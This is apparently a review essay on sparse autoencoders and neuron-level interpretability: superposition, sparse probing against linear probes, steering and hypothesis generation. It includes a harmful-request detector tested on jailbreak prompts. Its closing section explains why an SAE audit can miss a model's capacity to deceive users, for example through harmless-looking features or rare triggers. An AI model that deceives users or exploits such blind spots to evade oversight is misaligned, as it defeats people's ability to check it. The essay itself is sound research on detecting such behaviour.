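Even a perfect sparse description of a model's activations might not describe how the model works. For example, a model that draws animals might use its first 30 layers to turn each request into 50 numbers, such as height, neck length and furriness, and its later layers to draw the picture from those numbers alone. A sparse description of the activations after layer 30 might include a "giraffe" latent, even though the later layers don't compute with that concept.

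If we now train an SAE on layer 31 using many requests for many animals, training will favor a latent for giraffes, another for elephants and, in a larger SAE, one for fat giraffes. Every giraffe has nearly the same 50 numbers, so a single latent can reconstruct its activation, whereas a dictionary of the model's own variables would need up to 50 active latents. The same conclusion follows from Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary of unlimited size has a latent for every ray of the data.

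These latents would be interpretable, and they would recur in every training run if giraffes were common enough. But they would be a poor guide to how the model draws. If someone set the 50 numbers to describe a horse with a horn, the model would draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none, and a list of animal latents gives no reason to expect that.

One reply is that a language model performs many tasks, but only a few of them on any one token. Suppose it had 500 tasks, each with 50 variables of its own and 1,000 common combinations of them. An SAE would need 25,000 latents to learn the variables and 500,000 to learn the combinations, so one with 32,768 latents would have room only for the variables. Its code would also be fairly sparse, because the variables of tasks not being performed would be zero. On this view, the drawing model is a misleading example because it has only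 one task, so nothing in it is sparse except the data. But the reply depends on the SAE's settings, because a low L0 or a very wide dictionary still favors combinations.

Another reply is that "giraffe" may be a real feature of a language model after all. Later layers need to recall facts about giraffes, such as where they live, and may well respond to the giraffe direction in particular. But this creates a new difficulty for the true-basis claim. The model would then use both the giraffe direction g and the directions for height, neck length and so on, while the activation for a giraffe is just

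x = g = 2.1 × height + 1.8 × neck length + …

Adding up all the features the model uses would count the giraffe twice and give 2x. So each feature could have a direction and a role in the computation even if the activation isn't the sum of them all. The "Einstein" latent raises the same problem, since the model could use both Einstein and scientist. An SAE has to use one description or the other, and we can't tell from activations alone that the model uses both.

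### The case for neurons

Researchers who want to know what a model computes with could start with its MLP neurons, which are units its designers built in. Each neuron reads the residual stream, produces one number, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. In many current models the number can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a neuron may respond to one thing with a positive number and to something different with a negative one.

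SAE researchers moved away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, and superposition was the leading explanation. But Shi and colleagues note that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, because rotating perpendicular features away from the neuron axes is enough to cause it. For example, features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) fit in two dimensions without interfering, yet each of the two neurons responds to both.

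In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the field's early evidence. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature appears to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recover the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata reports that none do.

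InceptionV1 was also known for having almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, and didn't combine unrelated concepts. This contradicts the idea that a network with too little room packs unrelated features together.

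Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata says the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included.

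Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published more detailed measurements in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
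- Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. They identified roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later ones used its output.
- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

The descriptions also let a language model simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in the neuron's place repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

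The first and last of these numbers are the most informative because they measure effects on the model. The 95% is less impressive, since random text is an easy comparison. A language model recognized members of k-means clusters on Qwen2.5 about as well, which does not show that the clusters are units of computation.

An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared neurons with SAEs directly by tracing circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular output. It found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAE latents do. If that holds generally, an SAE trained on an MLP introduces reconstruction error while adding little sparsity.

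### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

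They read a neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method nudges the residual stream at one layer and measures how the final layer's activation changes. Averaging this effect over many texts gives a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by J, and then by the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores, shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

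Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

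The 1% figure is stronger evidence against superposition than counts of what neurons respond to. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron shared by two unrelated features would add some of both each time it fired. But the J-lens shows only concepts that the model can put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues believe that these rest on a much larger amount of processing that the model can't report. The count would miss a neuron's second concept if the model couldn't put that concept into words.

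### What critics answer

Neurons may look clean partly because of how researchers measure them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

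That is far more than an SAE uses. SAEs with an L0 of 150 on each of 60 layers would have 9,000 active latents per token in total, although the comparison is rough because the SAEs and the neurons wouldn't preserve the model's predictions equally well. Arora and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with this, since a circuit includes only the neurons that matter for one output. But accounting for everything a large model does on one token would mean examining a very large number of neurons.

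inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of each layer untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the required share down to 12%.

In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the expert neurons' apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens into groups first, since each expert receives only some of them. When they sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

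*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly. Descriptions that work on ordinary test documents may fail on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

Other researchers still find neurons hard to interpret. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread in large language models and presents a system of several AI agents to deal with it. Earlier work by a fellow of MATS, a research training program, looked for more than 100 features in seven models. It found that early layers represented many features in superposition, using combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to broader features of the context. Those models had at most 6.9 billion parameters,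 and Cammarata would probably attribute some of the difficulty to older designs and weaker tools. But the results suggest that the answer may vary by layer, and a single figure like 90% would hide that variation.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, part of the case for most SAEs still holds, because researchers usually train them on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. If both had it, interference would add too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream, because every neuron in every layer adds its own output vector to it, and the neurons far outnumber its dimensions. Most of these vectors must therefore overlap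 with others, however clean each neuron is.

The neurons also supply a dictionary. At any layer, the residual stream is exactly the sum of the token's starting vector, the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs so far, and any constants they add. Each MLP output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. This description of the MLPs' contribution uses the model's own parts, needs no training and has no error. But it isn't sparse if a large model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for a token. An SAE gives a much shorter description by combining these contributions, though the model may or may not use the combinations as units.

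Shone and Dunlap's finding about layers is encouraging for SAEs. If a neuron's output means roughly the same thing wherever it enters the stream, later parts of the model must read many directions consistently, as the true-basis claim requires. But consistent directions could still form rings, or two of them could represent the same concept, such as giraffes. Goodfire's researchers haven't settled on a unit. Bhalla and colleagues propose curved shapes and Tigges and colleagues propose neurons, though the papers share three authors. The two proposals are compatible if neurons cover a curve as latents do, with one responding to cold weather and another to heat. Even with an accurate description of each neuron, someone would still have to discover that the two belong to the same curve.

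## Are sparse autoencoders better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting known ones?

Researchers can use latents without settling whether they are a model's own units. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that how well this works depends on whether the researcher starts with a concept. Some tasks start with a known concept, as when a company wants to detect harmful requests or make a model talk about baseball. Others look for an unknown one, as when someone wants to know what distinguishes the headlines people click on. Peng and colleagues, three of whom also proposed the atomic theory, place the main failures of SAEs in the first group and the main successes in the second.

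"Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the concept as the answer to the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. The paper's first version, in 2025, was titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The 2026 version is milder and accepts that SAEs sometimes do well on known concepts too.

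### Harmful requests in disguise

In a Google DeepMind experiment on detecting a known concept, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B to recognize when a user wants help doing harm. The 4,046 training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions, and the 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other collections. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the test used jailbreaks that weren't in the training prompts. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words, so a classifier couldn't rely on alarming words alone.

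The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the training collections. A classifier that uses only a few latents should be less prone to this, provided the latents match the relevant concepts.

The results were the opposite. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best single latents scored lower than the probe. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chats helped, but not enough to match the probe.

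Part of the problem came from the SAE's reconstructions, before any latents were chosen. When the researchers trained a linear probe on these reconstructions instead of the real activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts. But the ordinary probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied it. This experiment could therefore show that SAEs do worse than ordinary probes, but not that they do better.

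SAEs did help the team prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes unless they had read through the data.

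### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples.

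They tested whether SAEs would help a researcher who already has other methods. For each task, they tried five standard methods on the activations, picked the one with the best validation score, and measured it on test data. They then repeated this with the SAE classifiers added to the list. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

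SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in harder conditions either. The researchers tried training on as few as two examples and on classes as unequal as one to nineteen. They also flipped up to half of the training labels, and for that test they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. On eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the SAE classifier often did worse than logistic regression.

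In one of those eight, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent did so with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score dropped to 0.64 because the latent isn't active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't specify a language.

Some earlier evidence for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with weak baselines. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs when classifiers used latents from every token of a text, not only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. The SAE classifiers beat a baseline that used only the last token on 19.6% of the datasets, but on only 8.7% when the baseline could use every token too.

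### What labels add

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE has the same form as a linear probe, so training a probe could produce the same classifier. With enough labeled data from the same source, the probe should be at least as accurate as the best latent.

Some of a probe's extra accuracy can come from avoiding absorption. The absorbed "starts with S" latent missed the word "short", but labels would push a probe toward the model's "starts with S" direction, which picks out every S-word. A classifier that uses several latents can draw boundaries that a linear probe can't, but it has no information beyond what is in the activation, because the SAE computes the latents from the activation.

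SAEs have a better chance against linear probes when labels are scarce. If the classes are balanced, a latent unrelated to the concept will match a given label about half the time, so only about one in a million unrelated latents would match all 20 labels in a set of 20 examples. Twenty examples could therefore be enough to find a perfect latent among 16,384, while a linear probe has to fit thousands of weights from the same examples. But this only helps if the SAE has a nearly perfect latent for the concept. The lack of any average gain in the small-data tests suggests that it usually doesn't, or that a linear probe needs fewer examples than its number of weights implies.

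### Does sparse probing test the right thing?

Marks objected that these experiments don't test whether an SAE has decomposed activations well. Even with a perfect decomposition into understandable latents, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and if they don't, that should lower hopes for interpretability in general. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true directions might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

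Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and others had done this with a classifier that inferred people's professions from short biographies but had also learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to concern gender, without labeled data that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well, so Marks became less confident that the method would work on harder cases. He still thinks the method addresses a problem that almost no other technique can.

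This case does not fit neatly into the division between known and unknown concepts, because the researcher knows the concept but lacks the labels to train a probe for it. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from situations like this, and only about 35% from discovering problems nobody anticipated. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such situations would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

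The Google DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a linear probe finds a useful direction for it and an SAE doesn't. One team member would have been happy with an SAE that came close to the probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAE lacked the right concepts. He added that the team also changed its priorities because of other failed applications and faults such as absorption. This seems a fair reading of the experiment, which is good evidence that SAEs are a poor replacement for probes but weaker evidence about whether their latents are real.

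### Steering toward a known concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for latents, so each one was the label of a latent in the SAE they were testing. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed it, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples. The detection test also included harder examples that used a related word in a different sense.

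The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat one word.

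| Method | Concept-specific training examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting the model | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its label | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
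| Latent chosen using the examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows show how much of the SAE's trouble with detection came from its labels. Picking a latent with the training examples instead of the labels raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often had a latent that could detect the concept, but it wasn't the one whose label named the concept. This result partly favors SAEs, but a classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the test doesn't require much understanding.

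The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents did, so the argument for labeled probes applies only to detection. A direction can separate texts with a concept from texts without it even if adding that direction to the model's activations has little useful effect on the output. Prompting steered best, but it has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the SAE's poor performance comes from Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

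### Choosing latents by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. A label usually describes the texts that activate a latent, but steering depends on how the latent changes the output, and few latents have a clear connection to both the input and the output. For example, one latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary". Strengthening it a little does nothing, and strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school". In contrast, strengthening a later-layer latent whose direction favors "hair" can make the model mention hair naturally in a sentence.

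To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favors most, strengthen the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, and measure how likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes one run of the model per latent and no examples of the concept. They then evaluated latents with high scores on the 500 concepts in AxBench, using Gemma 2 9B:

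| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering explains most of the improvement over the original result at layer 20, but only about a quarter of it at layer 31. The rest was there before filtering, so it must have come from other differences between the two setups. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. In a sample of latents from every layer, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60%. Filtering is a good way to find latents that can steer, but it doesn't help someone whose concept belongs to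 an excluded latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They measured how well each latent predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches per site. For several sites, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. But the LoRA score was for different concepts, and the tags, such as "baseball", were simpler than many of Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the labels.

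When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped using the output score, steering got only slightly worse, so latents that closely match a human label often do affect the output in the expected way. This modestly supports the idea that some latents are directions the model uses. However, the method needs labeled text, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores isn't the best choice for steering, and that adding split latents whose directions resemble a probe's can help.

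### Why discovery tolerates unreliable latents

A latent used only as a source of ideas doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a concept appears in 30% of one set of texts and 10% of another, and the SAE's latent for it misses half of the cases. The latent is then active on 15% of the first set and 5% of the second. With 1,000 texts in each set, this gap of 10 percentage points is more than seven times the typical chance variation, so it is easy to notice. But missing half of the cases would make the same latent a bad detector.

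Peng and colleagues add that the researcher can check the idea without the latent. If a latent leads someone to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test whether those about protests do. This catches latents with bad labels or odd boundaries, but it can't catch concepts the SAE missed, since researchers check only the ideas they got from latents. An SAE used for discovery therefore still needs to cover many concepts, though it can cover them roughly.

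Peng and colleagues' main example from inside a language model comes from an Anthropic study of how Claude writes rhymes. After Claude finished a line ending in "grab it", and before it wrote the next one, a latent for "rabbit" was active, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues point out that a latent for animals in general wouldn't have been precise enough to suggest that the model had planned the rhyme.

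### Hypotheses about labeled text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method called HypotheSAEs for data in which every text comes with an outcome, such as a headline and its number of clicks. It has three steps:

1. Turn each text into a single vector with an embedding model, and train an SAE on the vectors.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome. One way is LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, which sets most of them to zero.
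3. Have a language model label each selected latent. The label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

On synthetic data with known answers, the method's F1 score for finding them was at least 0.06 higher than any baseline's. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the baselines. It also used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models. The baselines included topic models, which group words that occur together, and a version without the SAE that selected entries of the text embeddings directly, so the SAE contributed something beyond the embeddings.

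The latents for speeches in the US Congress included one for criticism of congressional inaction and one for tax cuts that benefit the wealthy. Such latents can predict a speaker's party for uninteresting reasons. If one party spoke more often in budget debates, for example, its speeches would mention taxes more overall, even if both parties mentioned them equally often within each debate. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that researchers can account for such factors when selecting latents.

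Testing thousands of latents will also produce many chance findings, a problem that knockoffs address. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the method to economics and combines it with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once. Even when a hypothesis passes these tests, the result shows only that a concept is correlated with an outcome. For example, even if surprising headlines get more clicks, adding surprise to a headline might not increase its clicks.

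### Comparing, sorting and searching texts

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE to describe texts that have no outcome attached. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, record each latent's highest strength on any token, and treat the resulting list as a summary of the text. When they compare Grok-4's answers with those of other models, they run the answers through Llama, so the latents describe the answers rather than the activations of the models that wrote them. The method therefore needs latents to be useful categories for text, but they don't have to be the true directions of the model under study.

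To find differences between sets of texts, the researchers look for latents active in more texts from one set than from the others. They relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences and have a language model condense the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then checks every text for the proposed property. This showed that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models of the time. In one answer, Grok-4 pointed out that a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking about a basket.

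The baselines used a language model to list differences between pairs of answers, then either summarized the lists or grouped similar items. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than the baselines' did, and they took fewer tokens to produce:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarized | Language model, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several leading models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
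| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a note about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the SAE's summary of a text can be reused in every comparison, while the baselines have to process the text again each time.

**Correlations.** The same summaries can reveal properties that occur together unexpectedly. The method looks for pairs of latents with unrelated labels that are active in the same texts much more often than chance would predict. As a test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model given all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

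They then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with a latent for hope in the responses. They read the examples and found that this was because many solutions to math problems ended with "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase. On new prompts, it did so when a problem had several parts and a character in it, and sometimes even for coding problems. The language model baseline did not find this correlation.

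Researchers can cluster texts using only the SAE latents relevant to a chosen property. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions to school math problems and kept the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". Clustering by these latents separated different ways of writing a solution, such as introducing steps with "first" and "then". Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, even when the embedding model accepted instructions about what to focus on. The SAE clusters were not very distinct, though. Using only descriptions of the clusters, a language model matched 55% to 75% of the texts in each SAE cluster to the correct cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.

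**Retrieval.** The last task was to search for texts with a given property, using 30 to 50 queries on each of six collections. The SAE generally matched or beat the baselines. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating itself. The SAE worked best on texts similar to its training data, and combining it with the strongest baseline worked better than either alone.

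This success at retrieval doesn't fit a simple division between known and unknown concepts, because retrieval starts from a known concept. As with the removal of gender latents, the researcher can name the concept but has no labeled examples of it. Having labels seems to matter at least as much as knowing the concept. A probe is hard to outperform at detection when labeled examples are available, but an SAE provides thousands of rough detectors that can be used without them.

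### Could a language model just read the texts?

Most of these comparisons favor SAEs over a language model that reads the texts by itself, probably because an SAE makes the same measurements on every text. A language model reading a pair of answers reports whatever stands out in that pair, so it may never report a small difference that recurs across pairs. One could ask it about each property separately, but covering all 61,521 labels that Jiang and colleagues had for their SAE would take 615 million answers for 10,000 texts, whereas the SAE measures them all in one pass over each text.

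In both HypotheSAEs and the comparison of model answers, a language model still labels the SAE's latents and checks the results. The comparison is therefore between a language model that gets its candidate concepts from an SAE and one that proposes its own. The SAE's candidates tend to be more specific, such as asking a clarifying question, where the language model alone might propose something as broad as flawed reasoning.

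The SAE's list of candidates can also have gaps. Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many latents for harmful content, which probably explains why about 4,000 of the 65,536 latents had no label. A researcher looking for harmful behavior could miss it simply because the relevant latents had been removed.

The language model baselines may also be out of date. Jiang and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model even in 2025, and had it read answers in pairs or texts in batches. A current model could work as an agent that proposes a property, counts it across the whole collection and revises its proposal, but they didn't let their model do this. The token counts also leave out the compute used to train the SAE, although a researcher can use a public one instead of training their own.

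For a few hundred texts, asking a strong language model is simpler and may work as well. SAEs are easier to justify for large collections, repeated comparisons and patterns too weak to notice in any one text. The commenter who compared SAEs with clustering algorithms doubted that they were better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources. Later results show that SAEs are better than some baselines at this, but not that they are better than the best current models.

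### From a latent to a tested classifier

A made-up example shows how the two uses fit together. Suppose a company has replaced its chat assistant with a new version and wants to know what changed. It puts the same 5,000 questions to both versions, runs the replies through a reader model with an SAE, and lists the latents whose frequency changed most:

| Latent's label | Old version | New version |
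| --- | --- | --- |
| Colons before lists | 41% | 63% |
| Advice to consult a professional | 6% | 19% |
| Phone numbers and contact details | 4% | 12% |
| Veterinary care | 1% | 4% |

A researcher first corrects bad labels by reading replies on which each latent is active and similar replies on which it isn't. The "phone numbers" latent turns out to be active mostly on phrases like "call your doctor", and the "veterinary care" latent on replies that send pet owners to a vet.

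Three of the latents therefore seem to belong to one concept. To correct this feature splitting, the researcher merges them into a group that counts as active on a reply if any of the three is active. The group is active on 10% of old replies and 30% of new ones. The latent for colons reflects a real change in formatting, but the company doesn't care about that change, so the researcher discards the latent.

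The next step is to define the behavior in writing. A reply counts if it tells the user to consult a professional and doesn't answer the question. A full answer that ends with "see a doctor if it gets worse" doesn't count. This definition replaces the boundary that the SAE's training happened to produce with one that matches the company's concern.

The researcher then labels 600 replies by hand. Half are replies that activate none of the three latents, because without them the researcher couldn't find what the latents miss.

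| Group | Replies | Labeled | Fit the definition | Estimate for whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old, active | 500 | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Old, inactive | 4,500 | 150 | 6 | 180 |
| New, active | 1,500 | 150 | 105 | 1,050 |
| New, inactive | 3,500 | 150 | 9 | 210 |

By this estimate, 9.6% of old replies and 25.2% of new ones fit the definition. The change is real, but it is about 16 percentage points, not the 20 estimated from the latents. The latents had a precision of 68% and a recall of 78%. They missed about 390 replies that fit the definition, perhaps because of absorption. The researcher also picked these latents because they differed most on these particular replies, which favors differences that arose by chance. Labeling some replies to new questions would correct for that.

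If the company wants to monitor every future reply, the researcher can train a linear probe on the reader model's activations, using the 600 labels. The probe can learn to recognize replies that all three latents missed. It can also learn a shortcut, such as treating any reply about medicine as a referral to a doctor, so the training data should include medical questions that the assistant answered in full.

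Finally, the researcher tests the probe on replies that weren't used to train it. Both versions answered the same questions, so all replies to a given question must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognizing the question. The test should also include topics that were absent from training, such as taxes or building permits, since classifiers can fail there without warning, as the "living room" latent did in French. The researcher should compare the probe with the merged latents and with a language model given only the written definition. If the language model is as accurate as the probe and only a few thousand replies need checking, the company may not need the probe.

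## What can safety work use them for if latents are not true directions?

Much of the early excitement about SAEs came from a plan called enumerative safety, in which researchers list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. *Toy Models of Superposition* put forward this hope in 2022. Ordinary tests cover only the prompts someone tried, while a full list of features would also cover behavior nobody has triggered yet. This plan depends more than any other use of SAEs on the claim that latents are the model's true directions.

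### Why a missing "deception" latent proves little

Suppose a company reads the labels of all the latents in an SAE and finds none about deceiving users. Before it can conclude that its model won't deceive them, it has to establish four things:

1. The SAE has a latent for every feature. Rare features are the hardest to find, and a model that deceives people only in unusual situations might have a feature that is active on one token in a billion. The 40 billion tokens behind the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues would contain it about 40 times.
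2. The labels would reveal a dangerous latent. If a latent is active both on stories about liars and on the model's own lies, its label might be "fiction about dishonest characters", because stories would make up most of its examples.
3. The model can't deceive anyone by combining features that look harmless. A model could represent the right answer, represent what the user believes, and repeat the user's belief. It doesn't need a feature for deception to do this.
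4. Nothing important happens in the part of each activation that the SAE leaves out. As Bushnaq warned, a small rise in prediction error doesn't guarantee this.

How much the company learns from finding nothing depends on how likely the SAE was to reveal the feature if it existed. Say the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model has a feature for deceiving users. If the SAE never gives false alarms, Bayes' rule gives these results:

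| Chance that the SAE would reveal the feature | Chance that the feature exists, after finding nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

At 50%, the search only about halves the company's suspicion. Nobody knows which row applies to a real SAE, because finding out would require a list of the model's true features.

Finding a deception latent wouldn't settle whether a model deceives its users. A model needs to represent deception to predict the next word of a detective novel, so an honest model will probably have such a latent too. Safety researchers need to know whether the model uses the latent when talking to users, which requires an accurate account of the model's computation as well as a list of its latents.

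Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) considers such an account far out of reach. It notes that SAEs' reconstruction error shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove a component, the rest of the model can also partly compensate, making an important component look unimportant. Current models also work through long conversations, call tools and sample their words at random, which complicates the algorithm that researchers would have to explain. Neel Nanda, one of the post's coauthors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

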